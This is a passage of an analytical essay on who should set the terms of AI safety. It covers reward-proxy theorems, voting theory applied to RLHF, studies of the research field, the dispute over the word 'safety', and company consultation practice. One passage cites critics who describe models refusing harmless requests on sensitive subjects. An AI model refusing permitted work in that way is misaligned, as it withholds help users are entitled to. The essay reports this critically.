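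### When the omitted features belong to people

Valenzuela and Harding report that Hadfield-Menell offered another interpretation of the result at the Stanford workshop, in which many people each value a different feature instead of one person valuing many. The mathematics stays the same, but the omitted features are now the ones valued by people whom the developers ignored. Those people miss out on the benefits and also end up worse off than they were before. Hadfield-Menell concluded that the formal argument for taking AI safety seriously is also an argument for letting more people take part in developing and deploying AI.

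For example, suppose a company divides 16 units of engineers' time among four groups to make a chatbot work in each group's language. Each group's benefit is the square root of its share, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. Equal shares produce the highest total benefit, with each group getting 4 units and a benefit of 2. An optimiser that counts only three of the groups gives each of them about 5.33 units and the fourth group nothing.

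| | Benefit to each counted group | Benefit to the fourth group | Total for the three | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Fourth group omitted | 2.31 | 0 | 6.93 | 6.93 |

A company that measured only the three groups would see their total rise from 6 to 6.93 and might report an improvement, although the true total had fallen from 8 to 6.93.

With square roots, the fourth group can lose at most 2. If each group's benefit is instead the natural logarithm of its share, the loss has no limit. Equal shares give each group 1.39, for a total of 5.55. When the fourth group's share falls to 0.01 units, its benefit is −4.61 and the total for all four is about 0.4. At 0.0001 units, the total is about −4.2, while the three counted groups have gained less than 1 between them. Logarithms may suit food or medical care, where losing the last of a supply is disastrous.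 Square roots are probably a better fit for a chatbot that works badly in one language.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth criticises the conditions for unlimited damage because they exclude every measure of utility that has a floor. Pursuing a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes testing instead whether the present state is better than every possible state in which some particular omitted feature is at its minimum. The square-root example passes this test if the groups start with equal shares, because 8 is more than 6.93.

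It fails the test from some other starting points. If the fourth group begins with 13 units and the others with 1 each, the total benefit is 3 + 3.61 = 6.61. Taking everything from the fourth group raises the total to 6.93, although that group's benefit falls from 3.61 to 0. So the theorem predicts that an omitted group will lose, but not that the total will fall. Adding up the benefits also requires one group's gain to be comparable with another's loss, which, as Neth points out, the model assumes.

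Members of the workshop audience questioned how well the formal details apply to real systems. In particular, the conclusion may not follow if the features are not independent. Suppose the fourth group's language resembles the third group's, so each unit given to the third group is also worth a quarter of a unit to the fourth. Equal shares then give the fourth group the equivalent of 5 units and a benefit of 2.24. If the optimiser leaves the fourth group out, it still receives the equivalent of 1.33 units and a benefit of 1.15, so it loses about half its benefit instead of all of it. Dependence can also make exclusion worse, as when landlords gain from a screening tool because it rejects more tenants.

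Before publication, reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) had raised a similar doubt about how far its results apply to current real-world settings, according to the meta-review from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The theorem also concerns the long run under a fixed proxy, whereas companies revise their objectives and may stop optimising well before anyone has lost everything.

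Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the damage is avoidable in principle. One remedy is to forbid the robot to change the omitted features. In the example with equal shares, this would keep the fourth group at 4 units. But if that group had started with 1 unit and the others with 5 each, the same rule would keep it at 1. A better remedy combines this restriction with regular changes to the proxy. At each step, the robot trades only between the feature whose increase would add the most utility for the resources used and the one whose increase would add the least. They prove that this process leads to the best possible state.

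Neth objects that it requires people to measure every feature, when they usually use a proxy because some features are hard to measure. If the features are people's interests, someone would have to find out what each group stands to gain or lose, and asking the group is an obvious way to do so. This supports consulting people more than it supports giving them a vote, since a company could include the fourth group's interests in the objective without letting the group vote.

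### Why including everyone does not settle the outcome

Suppose nobody is left out, and three groups of equal size vote on which problem a public budget for AI safety should address first. The options are bias, misuse (people using AI to do harm) and loss of control (AI systems acting in ways that people cannot correct).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Bias | Misuse | Loss of control |
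| Group 2 | Misuse | Loss of control | Bias |
| Group 3 | Loss of control | Bias | Misuse |

Two of the three groups rank bias above misuse, two rank misuse above loss of control, and two rank loss of control above bias. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so every option would lose a majority vote to another.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore pick the winner. If the groups first choose between bias and misuse, bias wins, but loss of control then beats it. If they start with misuse and loss of control, misuse wins, but bias then beats it. If they start with loss of control and bias, loss of control wins, but misuse then beats it. If the groups vote according to their rankings, the chair only has to hold back her favourite until the final vote.

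Disagreement does not always produce a cycle. If three voters each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations, about 6%, would produce one. A cycle is also impossible if there is one option that none of the groups ranks last.

When a cycle does occur, the choice of voting rule can decide the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Three well-known rules each produce a different winner.

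| Rule | How it treats these votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, so C has 25, B has 24 and A has 20 | C |
| Instant runoff | Removes C, which has the fewest first places, after which A beats B by 12 to 11 | A |
| Ranked pairs | Drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, which is A's 12 to 11 over B | B |

### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

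Changing the rule cannot remove every difficulty of this kind. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He asked for four properties:

1. The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
2. The collective ranking covers all the options and is consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
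3. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
4. The collective order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B. This property is known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that all four properties hold only under a dictatorship, where one person's preference for A over B prevails whatever the others want.

Majority voting lacks the second property, as the cycle shows. The Borda count lacks the fourth. In the vote on the safety budget, the Borda count gives each option 3 points. If Group 2 moves loss of control from second place to last, bias rises to 4 points while misuse stays at 3, although no group has changed its mind about which of those two matters more.

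Conitzer and colleagues explain that the usual way around the theorem is to relax the fourth property, which leaves many reasonable rules. The theorem therefore does not imply that fair collective decisions are impossible or that every vote has a hidden dictator. However, relaxing this property means that other options on the list can affect the result, so the people who draw up the list have some power over the result. Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings. Ratings that record how strongly people feel provide more information, but using them requires a way to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's.

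For AI safety, the theorem mainly undermines the claim that a model simply does what people want. When people disagree, what they want collectively depends partly on the rule for combining their views. That rule also needs to be justified, which is the bootstrapping problem that Steingrüber and Baum raised. Rules meant to protect minorities need justification too, including group-aware consensus, which multiplies a statement's rates of agreement across opinion groups.

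### Proposals for combining people's views

RLHF combines people's views, although its users seldom describe it as voting. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof that the standard method of training a reward model ranks answers exactly as a voting rule called the Borda count would. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each answer any score. The method therefore tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some strongly support and others strongly oppose.

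It can also be sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose three of five raters prefer a blunt safety warning to a gentle one, so the blunt warning wins by 3 points to 2. Someone then adds a reworded gentle warning, which all five raters rank just below the original. The blunt warning now has 6 points, but the original gentle one has 7 and wins. Language models easily produce many versions of the same answer, so this could happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though designers still have to decide which answers count as close.

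Real reward models can break an even more basic rule, that if every rater prefers one answer to another, it should score higher. A model scores all answers with one set of parameters, so fitting the other comparisons may lead it to score the preferred answer lower. A single comparison from each rater also doesn't show how strongly the raters feel. If they split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly oppose what the other half strongly wants. Two comparisons from each rater can distinguish these cases under some assumptions.

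Conitzer and colleagues propose making the voting rule explicit. Several people would rank the same set of answers, and developers would combine the rankings using a chosen rule and train the reward model on the result. In another version, a model learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and developers combine the predicted ratings of a simulated population that resembles the people affected. This would be cheaper than asking everyone, but the predictions would at best be evidence of people's views and would lack the authority of views people express themselves.

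They also warn that people may exaggerate to get their way. Suppose two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third honestly thinks it deserves 3. The average is 5, but the third rater can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. If the developers use the median instead, the result is 6 whether the third rater reports 3 or 0, so exaggerating gains nothing.

When majority preferences form a cycle, a lottery might be a suitable way to choose. In a maximal lottery, the model picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that a majority would not, on average, prefer the results of any other lottery. For the three groups above, each option would get a probability of one third. This could suit contested questions to which a chatbot can reasonably give different answers. It is a poor way to run a filter against dangerous requests, because a blocked user could ask again. For the safety budget,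 dividing the money among the three problems would be more sensible than choosing one at random.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want people to make collective decisions throughout an AI system's development, starting with whether anyone should build it for a given use. They match each stage to a type of voting problem. For example, people could set the conditions for release by voting for a small set of measures and using medians to set the thresholds. They could also vote on the mix of training data, veto model designs with unacceptable environmental impacts, and select the principles for a constitution.

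They also suggest ways to test a finished system. One test runs the system with and without a group's stated preferences and counts how often the group is worse off for having stated them. Another compares the system's output with what it would produce if it ignored everyone. These tests would be more informative than checking whether the system treats all groups alike, since a system that ignores every group would pass that check.

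Bachmann and colleagues do not specify who the stakeholders are, and they propose no institutions to run the votes. They also exclude the company that controls the system from the stakeholders, because the company ultimately decides how the system responds to everyone else's preferences.

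## Studies of the research field and of what the dispute changed in it

Researchers influence safety rules before anyone drafts them by choosing which dangers to study. Several studies have examined how researchers make that choice, whom they work with, and what they mean by "safety".

### Who sets the research agenda

Shazeda Ahmed, who trained in information studies, asks who gets to define what AI is and what it is for, according to UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*. She and four colleagues from Princeton studied AI safety with this question in mind. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), they argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The values come from effective altruism (a movement that looks for the ways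 to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future has great moral importance) and the study of existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects.

Their material comes from the community's web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities spread the community's beliefs and produce its knowledge at the same time. To illustrate, they imagine a computer science student at an American university whose path, they say, closely resembles real ones. The same community shapes the student's concerns, career and reading. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and follows forum debates about how AI will shape humanity's future. The student then takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted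 on the same forums.

Forecasts and prizes can work in a similar way. A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive influences which problems newcomers consider urgent, and prize organisers choose a question and pay outsiders to work on it.

Money also strengthened the effective altruist and longtermist communities and their influence on how outsiders think about AI. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-making body tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for organisations, research and media projects, many of which had this effect. The fund dissolved after FTX went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues describe the community as "still going strong" and still attracting sizeable donations. For about a year, one rich man's foundation had a good deal of influence over which questions about AI received money. Like private foundations in medicine or education, it owed the public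 no explanation of its choices.

A study of this kind can show how a set of beliefs spreads and why people who hold it turn up in companies, universities and policy organisations, but not that the beliefs are false, since a student may learn something true from a forum. It also cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other fields, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, and economists and physicists also have career networks and prizes. The study does give a reason to discount agreement within the field. If people enter AI safety largely because they find its premises convincing, their agreement about which harms matter most is weak evidence that anyone else would agree.

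The members also disagree more than the word "community" may suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewers met more opposition to such standard views than they had expected. The interviews ran from March 2023 to February 2024, and McLean gradually changed the questions, so the answers are not strictly comparable. Seventeen people are also too few to show how common each opinion is.

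Other writers look for the source of the agenda outside this community. Less than a decade ago, a university could afford the handful of processors needed to train a language model, but the breakthroughs that led to the GPT models came from OpenAI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced a *First Monday* special issue on the culture of AI safety, blame the industry. Hendrix reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that they wrote that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" appear to limit what mainstream computer science can publish.

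These explanations are compatible, since a movement can grow outside the companies and its members can then take jobs in them. But the claim about publishing is somewhat too strong, because the main conferences accept a great deal of work on bias, accountability and social harm.

### How far apart the two camps work

Writers on the research field often divide it into a "safety" camp, which works on loss of control, misuse and technical failure, and an "ethics" camp, which works on bias, accountability and harm to people now. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how separate the camps are by looking at who writes papers with whom.

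They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers that matched a keyword by accident. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper's score is its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of keywords, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. They classed the 2,874 papers that scored 1 as pure safety, the 2,959 that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the 609 in between as mixed. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers.

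Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same camp. To test whether chance could explain this, they compared the network with two null models, or randomized versions of it, running each 1,000 times. One kept the links but assigned the camp labels at random. The other kept each author's number of links but redrew the links at random. The real percentage was significantly higher than under either model.

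The 83.1% figure needs careful handling because 2,328 authors, more than half of the network, had mixed scores, yet the published percentages account for only two groups. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' links stayed within safety and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stayed within ethics. For every link between the camps, this implies about 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics, so 4.91 of every 5.91 links, or 83.1%, are within a camp. They cannot simply have left out the mixed authors, because the figure would then have been 100%. A paper cannot be both pure safety and pure ethics, so two pure authors from opposite camps could never have written one together. They seem to have placed at least some mixed authors in a camp, and the main text does not explain how.

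Authors also get their labels from the papers they share, so two people who write all their papers together will always have the same label, whatever they write about. This would push the percentage up even if researchers chose their co-authors with no regard for camp. Assigning labels at random removes this effect along with any real division, so a comparison with random labels cannot separate the two.

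Roytburg and Miller also state in their abstract that 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections between the camps, but in their results they report a similar figure for authors, not papers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting a safety researcher to an ethics researcher and counted how many pass through the best-connected people.

| Share of safety–ethics chains passing through | Real network | Random labels | Random links |
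|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The best-connected 5% of authors carry 88.1% of the chains, and they still carry 86.4% when the labels are random. A few prolific authors would hold this network together however it was divided, so the concentration is little evidence of anything specific to safety and ethics. The same applies to the network's fragility. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share for the top 5% fell to 50.8% with the real labels and to 47.5% with random ones.

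The paper's evidence on how often the two camps are connected is more useful. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were random. The camps seem to be further apart than chance would predict, but by less than the word "schism" in the abstract implies.

None of these figures measures intellectual influence. A safety researcher can read a paper on fairness, adopt its method and cite it without working with its authors, and a co-authorship network would not show this. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this limitation, but they preferred co-authorship because it is direct evidence of collaboration, whereas citations are a noisy sign of how people received an idea. They also left out preprints, journals and company reports, where a good deal of safety research appears.

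*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the titles and abstracts of 1,770 AI ethics papers with those of 1,780 AI safety papers. The ethics papers came from the two main conferences on the subject, and the safety papers came mostly from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. The terms found only in the ethics papers included participatory methods, which involve the people affected in designing or judging a system. Work on recourse, meaning a person's ability to challenge or change an automated decision, also appeared almost entirely in the ethics papers. Terms such as "backdoor attacks" and "machine unlearning" appeared mostly in the safety papers.

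This is the most direct evidence that researchers who call their work safety have seldom included participation in it. However, some of the contrast may come from the method, because a safety laboratory's experiment with public input could be classified as ethics if it appeared at an ethics conference.

The camps share more subjects than these terms suggest. For example, both study whether people can understand an AI system's decisions, but for different purposes. Ethics researchers ask whether someone who is refused a loan gets an explanation she can act on, and safety researchers ask whether engineers can see enough of a model's workings to control it. Both also worry about misleading benchmarks and weak governance.

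Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found signs that the camps are converging. They used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Over the years, safety abstracts came to resemble the average ethics abstract more closely. They warn that AI writing tools may have caused part of the recent rise in similarity, because these tools make everyone's prose more alike. Both camps also now write about language models, which could explain some of the rise. The trend is therefore poor evidence that the dispute over legitimacy changed what safety researchers do.

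Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, reject the division into two camps as a false binary built on stereotypes. The large number of mixed authors in the co-authorship network supports their view. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that the differences are real, and recommend that researchers state them openly while working together on shared problems. Such cooperation could improve the research considerably without giving people outside the field any part in it.

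### The quarrel over the word "safety"

Researchers also disagree about which of this work should be called "safety". Albergotti collected their views in March 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for more than a decade, wanted one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. He said different risks need different thinking. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with existential risks, asked people to be specific and say "deepfakes" if they mean deepfakes.

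Nelson replied that the narrow meaning was the new one. In her account, academic researchers and then companies' trust and safety teams had always used a broad definition, until Britain's AI Safety Institute tried in late 2023 to restrict it to technical problems with future systems. American policy at the time also covered young people's mental health, fraud against older people, and surveillance of workers. Albergotti, by contrast, writes that for most of the previous decade only a small group used the term, to refer to catastrophic risks.

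Harding and Kirk-Giannini provide evidence for both histories. A 2016 paper that set much of the field's early technical agenda defined its subject as "unintended and harmful behavior" in real-world AI systems, which fits Nelson's account. But they also find that people have used "AI safety" to refer to catastrophic risks for as long as the phrase has existed, so neither side can settle the dispute by claiming to have used it first.

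Each side also suspects the other's motives. Yudkowsky guesses that bias researchers want to broaden the term to stop work on preventing extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that a narrow definition lets developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. Neither offers evidence that anyone intends this, though a definition can have such an effect even if no one does.

A more practical objection to the broad meaning is political. One person who attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee told Albergotti that grouping content moderation with biological weapons could make the public see all AI safety as "woke AI". Albergotti agrees, and compares the broad meaning to asking America's workplace safety agency to handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions as well. The comparison is a good argument for dividing the work between agencies, but it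 does not show which agency should keep the word "safety". A government can decide that for itself, as Britain's did when it renamed its institute.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad meaning of AI safety by asking what a definition is for. They want it to explain why typical projects in the field belong together and to help reduce harm. They believe most researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but in practice many treat work on bias, privacy and concentrated power as marginal.

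They compare the broad definition with two narrower ones. Defining AI safety as preventing future catastrophes arbitrarily excludes much of the field's own technical work, which consists of experiments on present models. It also separates problems with a common cause, such as hate speech and bomb-making instructions, which a model produces because of what was in its training text. Defining AI safety as a branch of engineering excludes philosophical work on whether AI systems would seek power, and proposals to license powerful models. They also argue that any narrower definition gives some projects useful for reducing harm a lower priority before anyone has considered their merits.

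This last argument is less helpful than it looks because it assumes a ranking that real funders do not have. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a research community that ranks every project by how much harm it would prevent, and such a community would obviously prevent more harm than one that ranks projects differently. To make that ranking, funders would have to weigh a small chance of extinction against a large number of unfair loan refusals, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about the merits of the projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophes will not rank higher, and Yudkowsky would surely reject that.

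Their practical advice is easier to accept. They recommend that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms publish in the same places, that companies merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders support work whose authors do not present it as a defence against catastrophe. A broad field can accommodate Yudkowsky's point about different problems, as medicine includes both cardiologists and epidemiologists.

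Even the broad definition leaves out the question in the title of Lazar and Nelson's editorial. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the editorial as an earlier proposal for a wider field, but they write that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of reducing harm, and so fall outside AI safety as they define it. A company could therefore adopt the broad definition and still treat the question of who gave it the right to decide as outside AI safety.

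### The distraction argument

The dispute is partly about resources. Critics of work on existential risk argue that it takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. The critics object that justice for these people has to wait until researchers have dealt with dangers that may never arise.

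The argument assumes that the resources would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, which is doubtful for some of the money. The Future Fund existed to support longtermist causes, and if its donors had lost interest in AI, they might have paid for research on pandemics instead. Paper counts are not evidence that safety has crowded out ethics either, since Roytburg and Miller found slightly more pure ethics papers than pure safety papers. But their sample includes two conferences devoted to ethics, and paper counts do not measure salaries or access to ministers.

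Government attention is a more plausible case, because a summit has one agenda and a minister has limited time. Roytburg and Miller write that major international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, citing the International AI Safety Report. That overstates the neglect, since the report lists bias, privacy, job losses and environmental damage among its risks, according to the summary in Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). Critics could still object that the report gives these risks too little weight.

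Defenders of work on severe future harm can reply that such harm would also fall hardest on the people with the least say. If someone used AI to start a pandemic, those without good health care would probably die in the greatest numbers. If AI replaced workers faster than they could find new jobs, people without savings would suffer first. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, but most of the people killed would have had no part in the decisions that led to it, and many would have gained little from AI beforehand. Anyone who objects to present harms because they fall on people without power has the same reason to care about future ones.

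The reply shows that marginalised groups have a stake in preventing catastrophe, which critics who make the distraction argument tend to overlook, but not that these groups would set the same priorities as the researchers who invoke them. A tenant whom a screening model keeps rejecting may want that fixed before anyone studies systems that do not yet exist, or she may be more afraid of those systems. Researchers cannot find out which by working out where the harm would fall. The reply therefore gives safety researchers another reason to consult these groups, and it gives critics no reason to assume they already know the groups' priorities.

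Engineers, for their part, complain that ethics researchers' demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. The complaint is fair when the demand concerns the model, but often the demand concerns an institution. A right to appeal against an automated decision, for example, requires staff, deadlines and someone with the power to reverse the result. A bank could provide all of these without retraining its model.

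### What changed in the research itself

Much of the sociotechnical research of the past few years agrees with Lazar and Nelson. Judging whether the dispute caused any of it requires knowing when the work began and what reasons the researchers gave.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* appeared four years before the editorial and already made legitimacy part of its argument. The paper, which Roel Dobbe (now at Delft University of Technology) co-wrote, treated uncertainty about what counts as safe as a reason to let stakeholders dissent while developers are still building a system.

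Sociotechnical evaluation has a different origin. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in October 2023, three months after the editorial. They wanted to test a model's capabilities, then how people interact with it, and then its effects on society. For a model that can write false news stories, this would mean checking how convincing the stories are, whether readers believe them, and whether trust in real newspapers falls. In the reasons that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, Weidinger and her colleagues said they took inspiration from safety engineering and thought that advances in generative AI were breaking down the barriers between the communities that studied ethical risks and those that studied safety risks. These are reasons for measuring harm better, and they don't settle who decides what result is good enough.

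Criticism of RLHF addresses that question much more directly. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) ask which humans and whose values the method aligns a model with. They quote an influential paper in which Anthropic's researchers said they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. But crowdworkers need the income, so they have an incentive to guess what their employers want, and most of those employers are American or at least Western. The employers' values may therefore prevail both under this approach and under OpenAI's detailed instructions for InstructGPT, although Anthropic's approach sounds more open.

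Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues raise further objections. Raters judge examples out of context and cannot see harms that arise only when an institution starts to depend on a system. Companies do not normally tell the public who the raters were. Values change, but a trained model preserves what some people thought at one time. Refusing harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as a story about a trans person, can suggest that the subject is shameful. A company that decides what to refuse without involving users or their representatives risks paternalism and cultural imposition.

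These objections are about power. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues say that technical proposals for alignment neglect the role of democratic institutions, and they want people to design those institutions and their procedures together with the technology. Legitimacy is plainly one of their reasons. Their point about crowdworkers' incentives rests on earlier research into data work, not on a measurement of how much the incentives change the ratings. Their claim that language models cannot reason is far more contestable, but their argument about raters does not depend on it.

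Dobbe, who co-wrote that criticism, argues on other grounds in his response to the International AI Safety Report. He relies mainly on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who warns against confusing safety with reliability. A facial recognition system that identifies people very accurately may help a government persecute a minority. Weather models are often wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get up-to-date measurements and train for sudden changes. Making a model more reliable may therefore do nothing for safety, and a system can sometimes be safe even if it uses an unreliable model.

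Dobbe then criticises the definitions in the International AI Safety Report. Its glossary describes a system as one or more models combined with components such as interfaces and filters. Because this leaves out the people who use the system, it draws attention away from remedies such as training staff or banning certain uses. He also applies what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software lacks the limits that physical materials place on engineers, so developers keep adding functions until nobody fully understands what the software should or should not do. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because safety depends on the setting and a general-purpose system has no particular setting.

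He advises using simpler systems where lives are at stake. A hospital that chooses its own software could follow this advice. The advice is less useful for people who ask a general chatbot about their symptoms at home, since nobody chose that system for a medical purpose.

Dobbe's argument depends less on legitimacy. He observes that the International AI Safety Report does not discuss how its experts chose their list of risks or whether the list is complete, and he cites findings that industry dominates the European bodies that write AI standards. But his central claim is about how accidents happen, and it would hold even if everyone accepted the experts' right to choose the risks. He draws on an older engineering tradition and reaches conclusions similar to Lazar and Nelson's.

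Pluralistic alignment is the branch of technical research that deals most directly with disagreement about values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes three ways a model could reflect that disagreement. Suppose a user asks whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die. An "Overton" pluralistic model would set out the range of reasonable answers. A steerable model would answer from a particular point of view, such as a Catholic or a secular one, on request. A distributional model would give each answer as often as a chosen population does, so if 60% of that population favoured assisted dying, about 60% of the model's answers would too.

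Sorensen and colleagues' reason is that AI should serve people with diverse values. This is close to the concern about legitimacy, but a system can serve people well without giving them any control over it. Designers still decide which answers count as reasonable, which points of view a user may request, and which population the model should match. A model could reproduce British opinion on assisted dying exactly even if nobody in Britain had agreed that its maker should do this.

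Another drawback of steerability, according to Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, is its link to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user already thinks. They accept that steerability can be useful, but warn that it may reward agreeable answers over accurate or varied ones. Always giving a user her own side's view of assisted dying respects her values, but she may never learn why her neighbours disagree.

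Research in 2025 and 2026 has shifted from representing disagreement to deciding what to do about it. Gabriel and Keeling argue for fair processes on grounds of legitimacy. Halpern and colleagues' technical comparison of RLHF with voting rules matters whether or not the method is legitimate. Bachmann and colleagues address the dispute more directly, because they would let the people affected reject a system before anyone builds it.

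It is unclear how far such ideas have spread among safety researchers. In papers collected up to July 2025, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still found that the risk of misunderstanding conflicts between people's values was discussed almost exclusively in ethics papers.

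## How companies and governments set the terms in practice

Research on fair procedures makes a difference to the people affected by AI only if companies and governments use it. Interviews with staff, companies' published rules and recent government decisions suggest that companies and governments consult people fairly often but seldom let outsiders stop anything.

### What company staff think participation is for

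For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three outside experts about public participation in designing and developing AI. The researchers worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London organisation that accepts no funding from technology companies. The interviews took place between September 2022 and January 2023, before AI companies ran their best-known experiments with public input.

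Interviewees generally thought participation was good for society. One described an obligation to engage people from varied backgrounds, because a company has to understand people to solve their problems. Others linked participation to accountability or the company's legitimacy. Some also had commercial reasons. A practitioner at a large company said that engaging people should lead to a product that serves them better and therefore earns more. Staff who wanted to use participation against bias often had to explain to colleagues how it would raise revenue.

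These purposes are compatible as long as the people consulted want a better product. They conflict when people might want the company to abandon the product, because consulting them would then be hard to justify as a way to raise revenue.

The interviewees described several obstacles to participation. It takes money and time, and many practitioners lack the skills to work with community groups over long periods. Companies are often unclear about who should organise it, so projects tend to start only when a particular design problem comes up. Companies also have little reason to publish what they learn, and one interviewee thought that details of the methods might count as intellectual property. General-purpose models make participation harder, because people find it easier to discuss a particular product than a model with many uses. One company asked members of the public about the benefits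 and harms of AI models in general, and did not find the unfocused discussion useful.

Some practitioners also worried about exploiting the people they consulted. One remembered being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person said a company could treat a few conversations with Black people as proof that its system was fair.

When Groves and colleagues asked the practitioners which methods they had used, most described projects they had only heard about. They most often mentioned consulting people about a product's design or usability, usually specialists from outside the company rather than members of the public.

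A sample of nine practitioners is too small to show how common any of this is. Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations and posted two messages in online groups for people who work on responsible technology. Twelve people explicitly declined, a couple of them because of burnout, and everyone who agreed worked in North America or Europe. Some interviewees may have kept quiet about confidential projects, and an employee of a large company may not know what another team is doing. Still, many of them already had an interest in participation, and if even they had seen little of it, it was probably rare in the industry. Their accounts are also reasonable evidence that the obstacles exist, although people who support participation may be quicker to blame their managers than themselves.

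### What a larger survey found

For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), Kallina, Bohné and Singh surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. They recruited 99 of the 130 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Respondents answered most questions about one system they had worked on.

| Group | Respondents whose system affected the group | Respondents who involved the group |
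|---|---|---|
| People affected who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

By comparison, 58% had involved typical users. Of the practitioners whose systems affected non-users, at most about a third had involved any of them. Of those whose systems affected the general public, at most one in seven had involved members of the public.

Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it, and found no significant difference. But 4% of 130 is only about five people, so the test could have missed a considerable difference.

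The timing of consultation limited what people could change. The most common methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which usually come after a company has settled what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with its users or the people it affected. In nearly every case, managers at their own company or a customer's had imposed the objectives. Eight said the company's commercial interests could conflict with what they learned from the people they consulted. One had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group, but said managers responded only to the danger of bad press.

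Kallina and colleagues reviewed guidance from 29 organisations, including United Nations bodies and civil society groups. Of these, 26 recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance decision-making power, but only 11% of respondents in the survey gave a similar reason. The respondents came from many industries, so the figures describe commercial AI in general, not the few companies that train the most advanced models. Academic developers may do little better. Kallina and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 80 research articles, most of which reported involving stakeholders without letting them influence a system's core objectives.

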